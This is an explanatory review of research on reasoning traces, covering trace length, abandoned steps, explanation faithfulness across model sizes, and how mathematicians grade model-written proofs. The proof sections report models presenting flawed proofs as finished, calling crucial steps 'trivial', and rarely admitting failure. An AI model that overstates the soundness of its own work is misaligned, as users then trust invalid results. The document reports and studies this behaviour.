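Reasoning models make many local repairs. Lee and colleagues used language models to map 1,260 traces from five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B. On average, a trace contained 19.1 checks on a recent step and 6.1 on a complete answer. Corrected steps were more likely than the steps they replaced to be valid and to lead to the right final answer. Most of the erroneous steps in the reasoning models' traces were not used to derive the final answer.

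So a trace can contain wrong steps and still reach its answer by a valid route. An answer can also be right even though errors in the working were never corrected. In one multiplication test by Dziri and colleagues, 82.3% of the right answers came with at least one error in the working. The formula therefore underestimates how often an answer is right. It is better suited to an explanation offered as a finished argument, where one uncorrected false step makes the whole argument invalid.

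The independence assumption also fails. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This takes no planning, and nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly. But when Qwen3-32B had to answer without writing a reasoning trace, its chance of an error-free run dropped below one half within 15 turns.

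The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models that wrote no reasoning traces, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one. Because the researchers planted the errors, this is evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning traces were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that the software removed their old traces between turns, so they worked out each turn afresh.

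The error rate can also change from step to step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used puzzles that require a model to track the exact order of a set of items. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If every move had carried the same risk, 78% at 10 moves would imply about 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. The results suggest that later steps were riskier, though the comparison is rough because the paper counts the moves in the shortest solution, and a model may write more.

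None of this sets a fixed limit on the length of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add many numbers in one turn. GPT-5, released in 2025, completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add the numbers in separate groups, so the task doesn't require 2,176 steps that each depend on the last.

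### Longer traces often belong to harder questions

If long traces are more often wrong, accumulated error is only one possible reason. Another is that hard questions lead a model to write more and to make more mistakes. If a model answered an easy question and a hard question 100 times each, the longer traces could be wrong more often overall even if length made no difference to accuracy on either question.

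| | Short traces with a right answer | Long traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard question | 3 of 10 (30%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Both together | 84 of 100 (84%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Pooled together, the long traces look far worse, even though cutting them short would not have improved a single answer.

Several patterns in real data fit this account. On questions about images, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found that wrong answers generally had longer traces in tests of reasoning, but found no clear relationship between length and correctness in tests of perception. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a study of questions about what other people know and believe, errors clustered among the longest responses. This clustering was strongest on the most complex of three question sets and weakest on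 the simplest.

Length can still be a useful warning, because someone deciding which answers to check does not need to know whether the question or the trace caused the problem. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which trace length alone was a competitive measure of a model's confidence. A subtler measure may therefore succeed because it tracks length, so the paper also reports results that control for length.

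### The longest tenth

Zhai and colleagues found that accuracy fell as responses got longer. They had four models answer 150 competition maths problems three times each, then divided each model's 450 responses into ten equal groups by length.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, ninth tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth | Average words, longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
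| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

For DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller model trained on its output, accuracy rises with trace length at first and then collapses. Qwen3-30B-Thinking is almost as accurate on the longest tenth of its traces as on the shortest, though its accuracy dips in between. Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long trace is a sign that DeepSeek-R1 is having difficulty, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking routinely writes long traces.

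These results call for caution because each tenth contains only 45 responses, and the longest tenth probably contains more of the hardest problems. The researchers also report a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The longest traces from the two DeepSeek models are close to that limit for mathematical text, so some may have ended before the model reached an answer. Qwen3-30B-Thinking produced traces averaging 8,898 words, which would hardly fit within 8,192 tokens. This suggests that the limit did not restrict that model in the same way. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) warns of the same kind of distortion in its own longest traces.

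Zhai and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much of a correct trace the model needed. They cut each trace off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, forcing the model to answer each time. They called everything after the first cut at which the model answered correctly redundant. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the four models and two sets of maths problems. In six of the eight combinations, the typical trace needed only its first step. Counting words instead of steps changed the averages by less than five percentage points.

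A step that is redundant in this sense may still be necessary to the explanation. The researchers did not test the models with no steps at all, so a problem that a model could solve without any would still appear to need one. On the competition problems, the openings of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces were enough for GPT-4o-mini much less often than for the model that wrote them. Redundancy fell from 90.9% to 31.0% when GPT-4o-mini read the same openings.

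Zhai and colleagues attribute the excess length to outcome-based reinforcement learning. If training rewards only a right answer and another attempt can only help, stopping never earns more reward than continuing. They prove that under these conditions no strategy with a finite average length is optimal. The proof assumes that extra text never undoes earlier progress, which is doubtful if a failed attempt can cause errors later in the trace.

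### Comparing traces for the same question

The remedy for the difficulty problem is to have a model answer the same question many times. Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-oss-120B, for 300 competition maths questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. For every trace they calculated

adjusted length = length of the trace − average length of that model's traces for the question

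They adjusted correctness in the same way, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and then looked for a correlation between the two adjusted values. They left out questions that a model always or never got right, because those contribute no information.

For most models, shorter traces were still more often correct. This was most consistent on the harder maths questions. Results on easier ones were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. Most models were also less accurate when a larger share of the trace was checking or restating earlier work, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in maths.

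The best predictor was the share of abandoned steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each trace as a graph of steps and marked the attempts that the model had given up, which gives

failed-step fraction = abandoned steps ÷ all steps

A lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy for all ten models, in both maths and science. A failed step is one the model abandoned, whether or not it was false. A trace that contains the 35% mistake but no abandoned steps therefore has a failed-step fraction of zero.

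In another test, Feng and colleagues generated 64 responses to each question and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 2025 AIME, this raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. The result shows that the fraction predicts correctness. Feng and colleagues also present it as causal evidence, but choosing between finished traces doesn't change any of them, so it doesn't show that failed steps cause wrong answers. An early misunderstanding of the question, for example, may cause a model both to abandon more attempts and to get the answer wrong.

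He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, asked where length matters most. They sampled repeated answers to maths questions from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and divided the questions by how often each model solved them. To compare questions, they measured each trace against the right answers to the same question:

standardized length = (length − average length of right answers) ÷ standard deviation of those lengths

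Trace length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average right answer, or slightly shorter, and fell as traces got longer or shorter than that.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since accuracy has little room to vary on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. The method also favours a peak in the middle, because right answers define the average and so tend to lie closer to it than wrong answers do, especially when few answers are right. Still, the result helps explain why studies disagree, because a set of questions that is too easy or too hard for a model will show little effect of length.

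### Changing the trace

Feng and colleagues tested whether abandoned attempts do harm by editing traces that had ended in wrong answers, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B. They cut each trace off just after a failed branch and had the model continue it eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary.

| Model | Branch | Accuracy with branch kept | Accuracy with branch deleted | Accuracy with branch summarized |
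|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. This result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the question and the earlier text stayed the same. An idea that a model has written down and then abandoned can still lead it to a wrong answer. The Qwen3 models that ignored wrong totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment had an easier task, since those errors came from earlier turns and not from the trace they were writing.

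The size of the benefit is less certain. Traces that ended in wrong answers probably contain more misleading branches than usual, so editing typical traces might help less. The experiment also did not include deleting an equally long successful passage for comparison.

Making traces shorter in general has smaller effects. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models with a penalty for the share of a correct response that came after the first right answer. Before this training, wrong answers from Qwen3-8B tended to have longer traces than right ones. Training cut its average response from about 8,300 tokens to 5,900, but accuracy slipped from 69.9% to 68.7%, when it should have risen if length itself had caused the errors. For Qwen3-32B, responses became 40% shorter and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%.

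He and colleagues tried rewards in both directions. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the length and M the maximum length, the rewards were

short reward = y − L ÷ M

long reward = y + L ÷ M

The short reward made Qwen3-1.7B write less, and its accuracy improved on many of the questions that it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. Both rewards also favored correct answers, so shorter traces may not explain all of the improvement. With longer training under the short reward, Qwen3-4B's average length began to rise again as its wrong answers got longer. The long reward produced longer traces, but the later growth came with more repetition. Simply asking for more reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on Guo and colleagues' puzzles.

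He et al. let the rewarded length depend on the question. During training, their method compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of a model's answers to each question, and rewards whichever length is currently more accurate. This improved accuracy by up to 4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning and cut the length of Qwen3-4B's responses by up to 37% compared with the original model.

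These experiments changed the trace or the whole response. *Correct, Concise and Complete* also tested removing the summary, the text between the trace and the final answer that is meant for a reader. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on responses without summaries, its responses were 10% shorter and its accuracy was almost the same, at 70.1% compared with 69.9%. The model had already reached its answer by the end of the trace, so the summary added nothing to accuracy. But without the summary, a user who cannot see the trace gets no explanation.

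## Comparisons of smaller and larger models

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways. It may have more *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Its developers may have added reasoning training, and it may write more tokens before it answers. People call all of these changes "scaling", but any one of them could lead to better explanations.

*KG-o1* (2025) partly separates the effects of model size and reasoning training by comparing models of equal parameter count on questions that require several linked facts. Models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary ones, and adding parameters helped less and less as models grew. But the comparison covers only final answers. The models with reasoning training also wrote longer traces, so it doesn't establish whether the training itself or the extra tokens improved their results.

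### Plausibility

*Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of explanations from models of different sizes. The models were given a few dozen examples of each of four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering commonsense questions, spotting the more nonsensical of two sentences, and judging whether a post is offensive. The models wrote each answer followed by "because" and an explanation.

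For each model and task, three annotators rated each of 360 explanations on whether it justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 100, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0. The first three models in the table belong to the T5 family. The first two score columns are averages over the four tasks.

| Source of explanations | Parameters | Accuracy | Plausibility | Plausibility, offensive posts only |
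|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 family, base | 200 million | 63.9% | 28.5 | 21.4 |
| T5 family, large | 770 million | 73.6% | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| T5 family, 3B | 2.8 billion | 78.5% | 43.4 | 33.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 68.6% | 50.6 | 52.6 |
| People | – | – | 76.3 | 64.9 |

The plausibility of explanations rose with model size, but GPT-3's explanations still scored 25.7 points below the human ones. Annotators preferred GPT-3's explanations to those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, although GPT-3 was about 10 points less accurate. Size alone may not explain these differences, because this version of GPT-3 was also trained to follow instructions, and it learned the tasks from examples in its prompt, while the T5 models were trained further on them.

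Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For posts that weren't offensive, models learned to repeat one stock sentence, which scored above 90. When models had to explain why one sentence follows from another, they scored 15.6, 27.3, 27.1 and 27.1 in order of size, so the last two increases in size didn't improve the score. People scored only 63.5 on this task, so these inferences are hard to explain. The annotators rated only explanations of right answers, so the scores don't show how convincing the models were when they were wrong.

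### Faithfulness

A model can write more convincing explanations without reporting its own decisions any better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this with explanations in the form of edits. A model first classifies a text, for example a film review as negative. It then has to change the review as little as possible so that it would itself call the review positive. Finally it classifies the edited review. If the prediction doesn't change, the model was wrong about what would change its own mind. The score is

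faithfulness = edits that flip the model's prediction ÷ all edits

The researchers tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. These are the results when the prompt simply asked for the edit:

| Model | Flip rate, film reviews | Flip rate, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
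| LLaMA 3, 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| LLaMA 3, 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA 3, 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all settings, each doubling of parameters went with a gain of 11.9 percentage points in the flip rate (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). This holds the task, the model family and the style of prompt constant. Size made much less difference to how much of the original text survived, which the researchers measured as

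closeness = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

Larger models flipped their predictions by choosing better words to change, not by rewriting more of the text. With each doubling, closeness rose by only 1.4 points (0.5 to 2.3), and the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence rose by 3.2 points.

The 12-point figure is an average, and the gains shrink as models grow. On film reviews, the three doublings from LLaMA 1B to 8B added 77 points, while the roughly three from 8B to 70B added 2.5. Qwen2.5-72B is already at 94%, so it cannot gain another 12 points.

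A flipped prediction is also weaker evidence than the word "faithfulness" suggests. It shows that the edit as a whole was enough to change the prediction, but some of the changed words may have made no difference. If the prediction doesn't flip, the model may have failed to identify what drove its decision, or it may have edited the text badly. Small models are likely to be worse at both tasks.

In one version of the prompt, the model first listed the words that had led to its prediction and then changed only those. This version gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 settings and the best match with the words that people had marked, also in 15 of 20. But it lowered the flip rate, so the edits looked more like a person's reasons while fitting the model's own behaviour less well.

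Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, found no benefit from size in a similar test. On sentence pairs from the same source, Qwen2.5 flipped its prediction 64.8% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 67.2% at 14 billion, 64.2% at 32 billion and 61.2% at 72 billion. The trends in the two studies differ less than they appear to, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured the steepest gains below 7 billion parameters, where Wang and colleagues tested no models. The flip rates do differ, since Kalyvas and colleagues measured 92.0% for the 72-billion-parameter model with a comparable prompt that picks out key words first. One possible reason is that the models in their study chose between two labels, while those in Wang and colleagues' study chose among three.

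Wang and colleagues found that larger models gave more faithful explanations in ordinary prose. On a test that inserts a bias into the prompt, the faithfulness rate on sentence pairs rose from 52.6% for Llama 3 8B to 87.0% for Llama 3 70B, and from 90.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 95.6% for the largest.

Models with the same parameter count can also differ in how precisely they store each parameter. Many people *quantize* models, storing each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. Quantization lowered faithfulness by an average of 3.9% for prose explanations and 1.5% for edits, but larger quantized models were still faithful more often than smaller models at full precision.

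### Coherence and success

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements can both be true. In their example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both statements can be true if one of her chores is buying coffee for her colleagues.

An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, marked each explanation on two criteria:

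- *Coherent:* the explanation doesn't contradict the first statement.
- *Effective:* the first statement and the explanation together make the second statement most likely true.

An explanation succeeds if it meets both criteria. The test used 195 pairs of statements that the judge considered contradictory. Each model answered with its thinking mode off and again with it on, which changes how many tokens it uses to answer but not its parameters. The table gives the results for the Qwen3.5 family, with 95% intervals in brackets for the three smallest models. For the other two, the sample size implies a margin of roughly five to seven points either way.

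| Parameters | Coherent, thinking off | Coherent, thinking on | Successful, thinking off | Successful, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 72.3% (66.2–78.5) | 72.8% (66.7–79.5) | 11.3% (7.2–15.9) | 16.4% (11.3–21.0) |
| 2B | 66.2% (59.5–72.3) | 66.2% (59.5–73.3) | 18.5% (13.3–24.1) | 33.3% (26.7–39.5) |
| 4B | 76.4% (70.8–81.5) | 74.4% (68.2–80.5) | 13.3% (8.7–18.0) | 40.5% (33.9–47.7) |
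| 9B | 86.7% | 81.5% | 24.6% | 51.3% |
| 27B | 75.9% | 80.5% | 44.1% | 54.4% |

Coherence stays between 66% and 76% from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, with no clear trend. It is higher for the 9-billion-parameter model, but without thinking it falls back to 76% for the largest model. Success, by contrast, rises with each increase in model size when thinking is on, while with thinking off it barely changes between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters and then rises in the larger models.

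Coherence probably stays flat across model sizes because a sentence can be coherent without explaining anything. When Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.6-terra write explanations that sounded relevant but deliberately failed to resolve the contradiction, the judge rated 99.5% of them coherent and only 2.1% successful. Small models often produced similar explanations by accident, reusing phrases from the two statements without adding a reason.

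Thinking mode can make up for a large difference in size. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 40.5% of cases, close to the 44.1% of the 27-billion-parameter model with thinking off. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, benefited less, succeeding in 62.1% of cases with thinking off and 62.6% with it on.

More tokens are not better in themselves. The Qwen3.5 models typically wrote 5,000 to 6,000 tokens in thinking mode, and the GPT-5.6 models fewer than 200, yet GPT-5.6-luna gained 27 points from thinking, as much as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Within thinking mode, doubling the output length was associated with 44% lower odds of success (95% interval 32% to 55%), which would lower a 50% chance of success to about 36%. Chan and colleagues controlled for the model and for the share of human annotators who had called the pair contradictory. That share is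 only a rough measure of difficulty, so hard pairs may still account for some of the longer outputs.

Reinforcement learning on this task raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of murder mysteries, with thinking off, from 38.4% to at most 43.5%. Without this training, the model reached 57.2% when it thought before answering. This compares one short round of training with one thinking mode, and it measures answers rather than explanations, but it shows why the two need separate measurements.

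The choice of judge affects coherence scores more than success rates. GPT-5.6-sol, used as a second judge, gave lower coherence scores for every model in both modes, but only two of the 26 success rates moved outside the original intervals. Two of the researchers also marked 104 explanations by hand. On the 79 where they agreed, Gemma gave the same verdict 82% of the time. The researchers accepted only 17 of these 79 and Gemma accepted 21, but just 12 were the same. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any single success rate.

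### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

None of these scores measures how often a model reaches a right answer by bad reasoning. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on school maths, school science, and questions that require combining facts from several documents.

Three LLM judges (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored each step of a reasoning trace 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8. Mistral's reasoning was flawed for 50.2% of its correct answers, Llama's for 55.2% and Qwen's for 69.3%. Across individual model-task pairs, the figure ranged from 44.3% to 83.8%.

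The cut-off has a large effect because most of these problems need only a few steps. Suppose that a trace contains exactly one wrong step:

| Steps in the trace | Score | Flawed with a cut-off of 0.7? | Flawed with a cut-off of 0.8? | Flawed with a cut-off of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | 0.90 | No | No | No |

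Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best compromise between missing flaws and raising false alarms. But one wrong step can invalidate an argument of any length, and a trace of five or more steps can contain one and still pass. The score can also be too harsh. A four-step trace with two partly flawed steps scores 0.75, so it counts as flawed even though the judges called none of its steps wrong.

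The judges' errors matter just as much. If they wrongly gave 0 to one sound step in ten, independently of the others, they would call 34% of perfectly sound four-step traces flawed, but only 8% of five-step ones. The three judges agreed well on a sample of 500 steps, with a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but they could still share mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' study, LLM judges generally agreed with one another about explanations but only weakly with people.

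The 50 to 69% range therefore comes from one scoring method, and the true share of right answers without a valid argument could be well above or below it. The range is also a percentage of right answers, while the answer-justification gap is a percentage of all questions. If a model answered 70% of questions correctly and 58% of those answers had flawed reasoning, its gap would be about 41 points.

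All three models are nearly the same size, so the study can't show a trend with size. In 2026, Yeadon and colleagues tested much stronger models and found an error in about 16% of the solutions that reached the right answer, though most of those errors didn't undermine the argument. That error rate is far lower than the study's, despite harder questions, but human annotators marked those solutions by different rules.

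Advani's traces show that asking for more text is a poor substitute for reasoning training. Prompts telling the models to criticize their own work or verify each step lowered the reasoning score in 78% of conditions. Supplying the relevant facts usually raised it on maths and multi-document questions. Calculation errors, the most common kind, fell from 60.3% to 52.7% of the flawed steps, while invented facts and unjustified leaps made up a larger share.

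### Whether the gap grows with size

*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger models' explanations fell further behind their answers, which might happen if larger models know more answers without having to work them out. The researchers asked questions that take two or more facts to answer and compared the models' steps with Freebase, a database of about 126 million facts. To name Justin Bieber's brother, for example, a valid chain goes from Bieber to his father and from the father to his other son. The researchers called such a chain "faithful", but they tested whether it was factually correct, connected and led to the right answer, not whether it caused the model's answer.

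The gap in the table is the answer score minus the reasoning score, for two sets of questions.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning score, CWQ | Gap, CWQ | Reasoning score, GrailQA | Gap, GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7B | 25.2 | 11.3 | 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen | 7B | 19.4 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen | 14B | 27.4 | 13.0 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna | 33B | 15.9 | 28.6 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70B | 34.0 | 15.8 | 2.9 | 19.2 |
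| ChatGPT | 175B (unconfirmed) | 37.1 | 12.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 |

The gap between answer and reasoning scores doesn't grow steadily on CWQ. ChatGPT's gap is smaller than that of either Qwen model, and Vicuna's is an outlier. The gap tends to widen on GrailQA, but all the reasoning scores there are between 1 and 4, so the gap nearly equals the answer score and had to grow as the models answered more questions correctly.

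Such low scores may partly reflect the method, which treats Freebase as complete and so can reject a true step if the fact is missing. Two human experts confirmed that the method worked well, but they checked 100 ChatGPT responses on CWQ and none on GrailQA.

The ratio of reasoning score to answer score is 60% for Qwen-7B and 74% for ChatGPT on CWQ, and 12% and 18% on GrailQA. ChatGPT has the highest ratio of all six models on both datasets. A larger model can therefore give more unsupported correct answers than a smaller one, even though a larger share of its correct answers is supported.

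Later results are mixed, partly because they measure different things. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), models built their own networks of facts before answering. Performance rose with size, but DeepSeek-V3 also had the widest gap between answer accuracy and recall from its network, which suggests it was relying on knowledge it hadn't written down. This fits the explanation Nguyen and colleagues suggested.

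*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports a contrasting result. It compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The smaller model's reasoning was fully correct on 53% of questions that needed two linked facts, 16% of those that needed three and 9% of those that needed four. The larger model's share of fully correct reasoning fell much less as the number of linked facts increased.

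Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) disagree most directly with the 2024 finding. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, they quote it and report that among 24 models released from late 2024 onwards, the gap between answering and justifying shrinks for the best and largest. They attribute this to these models relying less on superficial patterns and doing more actual reasoning. The nearly perfect olympiad proofs of 2026 also make it hard to argue that stronger models must justify their answers worse. But the best of the 24 models had reasoning training that the 2024 models lacked, and they spend more tokens before answering, so parameter count alone can't explain the smaller gap.

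## Written proofs graded by mathematicians

When a question asks for a proof, the explanation is the whole answer. One problem from June 2026 asks for a proof that √3 is the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers. The question already gives the value, so a model gets no credit for guessing it. A mathematician grades the proof for validity and completeness, which neither final-answer accuracy nor a coherence score measures.

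Some proof questions are easier to answer correctly by luck. "Prove or disprove" has only two possible verdicts, and a model can often guess the answer to "determine, with proof" from a few small cases. But these questions also let graders see how often a model reaches the right answer and then fails to prove it.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

By early 2025, reasoning models could match top human competitors in contests that grade only the final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven of them on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a high school contest with six problems worth seven points each. Testing began within hours of the problems' release. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem, and two experts with olympiad experience graded each solution independently. The experts saw the finished solutions but not the reasoning traces,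 so the scores are for the explanations alone.

Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models released before the contest, with 10.3 out of 42 points (about 25%). A version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 later reached 12.6 points (30%), but the problems were public by then.

The graders recorded the first serious error in each solution, most often a flaw in the logic and rarely a mistake in calculation. OpenAI's o3-mini frequently labeled a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Models also generalized from patterns in small cases without proving that they always held, which is good enough when only the final number is graded. The models presented these flawed attempts as finished proofs, except for two in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

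Problem 5 asked for all positive integers k that make a certain expression a whole number for every n. The open model QwQ correctly deduced that every even k works, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues trace this error to reinforcement learning that requires a single boxed answer.

### Right answers without valid proofs

Inequalities are a good place to look for right answers with bad proofs. Suppose a question asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C is at most 2. A model could stop there and correctly answer 2, but it would not have shown that the inequality holds with C = 2 for every other pair. To prove that, it could note that (√a − √b)² is never negative and expand the square to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

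*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a test of 200 new problems written by olympiad medalists. In about half of them, the model must find the best constant, and in the rest it must determine which relation holds between two expressions. One LLM judge checks the final answer. Four others look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, rough approximations such as 1.414 for √2, and calculation errors. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five checks.

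| Model | Right answer | Right answer and all step checks passed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 65.5 |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 49.5 |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 54.5 |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 16.0 |

OpenAI's o3 gave about half as many right answers as Grok 3 mini but more than three times as many acceptable solutions, so ranking the models by their answers would be badly misleading.

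The figures are less reliable than they look because language models graded the steps. These graders agreed well with human labels on a small development set, but less well on calculations. The reasoning models also had a limit of 10,000 tokens. Under that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly and passed every check on 6.0%, but in a separate experiment on 40 of the problems it passed every check on 43%. With more tokens, o3 levelled off at around 31%.

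The steep drop also combines two kinds of failure. On average, the judges found a logical gap in 85.0% of solutions and a miscalculation in 6.8%. A gap may be a missing step rather than a false one, so although most of Grok 3 mini's right answers came without an adequate proof, some of those arguments may have contained no false steps.

Human graders found a smaller gap between correct answers and valid proofs, though it varied greatly between models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 problems, mostly from high school contests. Thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds marked each proof correct or incorrect, and 43% were correct. For 112 problems that also had a final answer, the researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer and asked the judges whether the proofs were valid.

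Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy but differed widely in how often their right answers came with a valid proof. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. o3 gave a correct proof for 59.5% of its answers.

The graders made mistakes too. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

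0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Two judges can overlook the same well-hidden error, so the true rate may be higher. To explain the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the rate would have to be much higher than 5%, and far higher for one model's proofs than for the other's.

Models wrote more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and stated in only 114 of them that they could not solve the problem. The model with the weakest proofs, o3, wrote 109 of those 114, but it was still more likely to submit a false proof than to acknowledge failure.

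### From olympiads to research problems

Olympiad scores rose within months. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, with 35 of 42 points. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored about 95% in an evaluation by MathArena, a benchmark project that several of the researchers behind *Proof or Bluff?* also work on. The best model available for the previous year's contest had scored about 25%. The problems differ from year to year, but a rise of about 70 points is too large to be explained by easier problems.

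Research problems are harder to grade, because often only a few specialists can follow the argument. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write problems in their own fields and grade the solutions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. The collection has grown to 77 problems, 23 of which were open research questions when submitted. Models can search the web and run mathematical software. Graders score each solution from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete). GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%.

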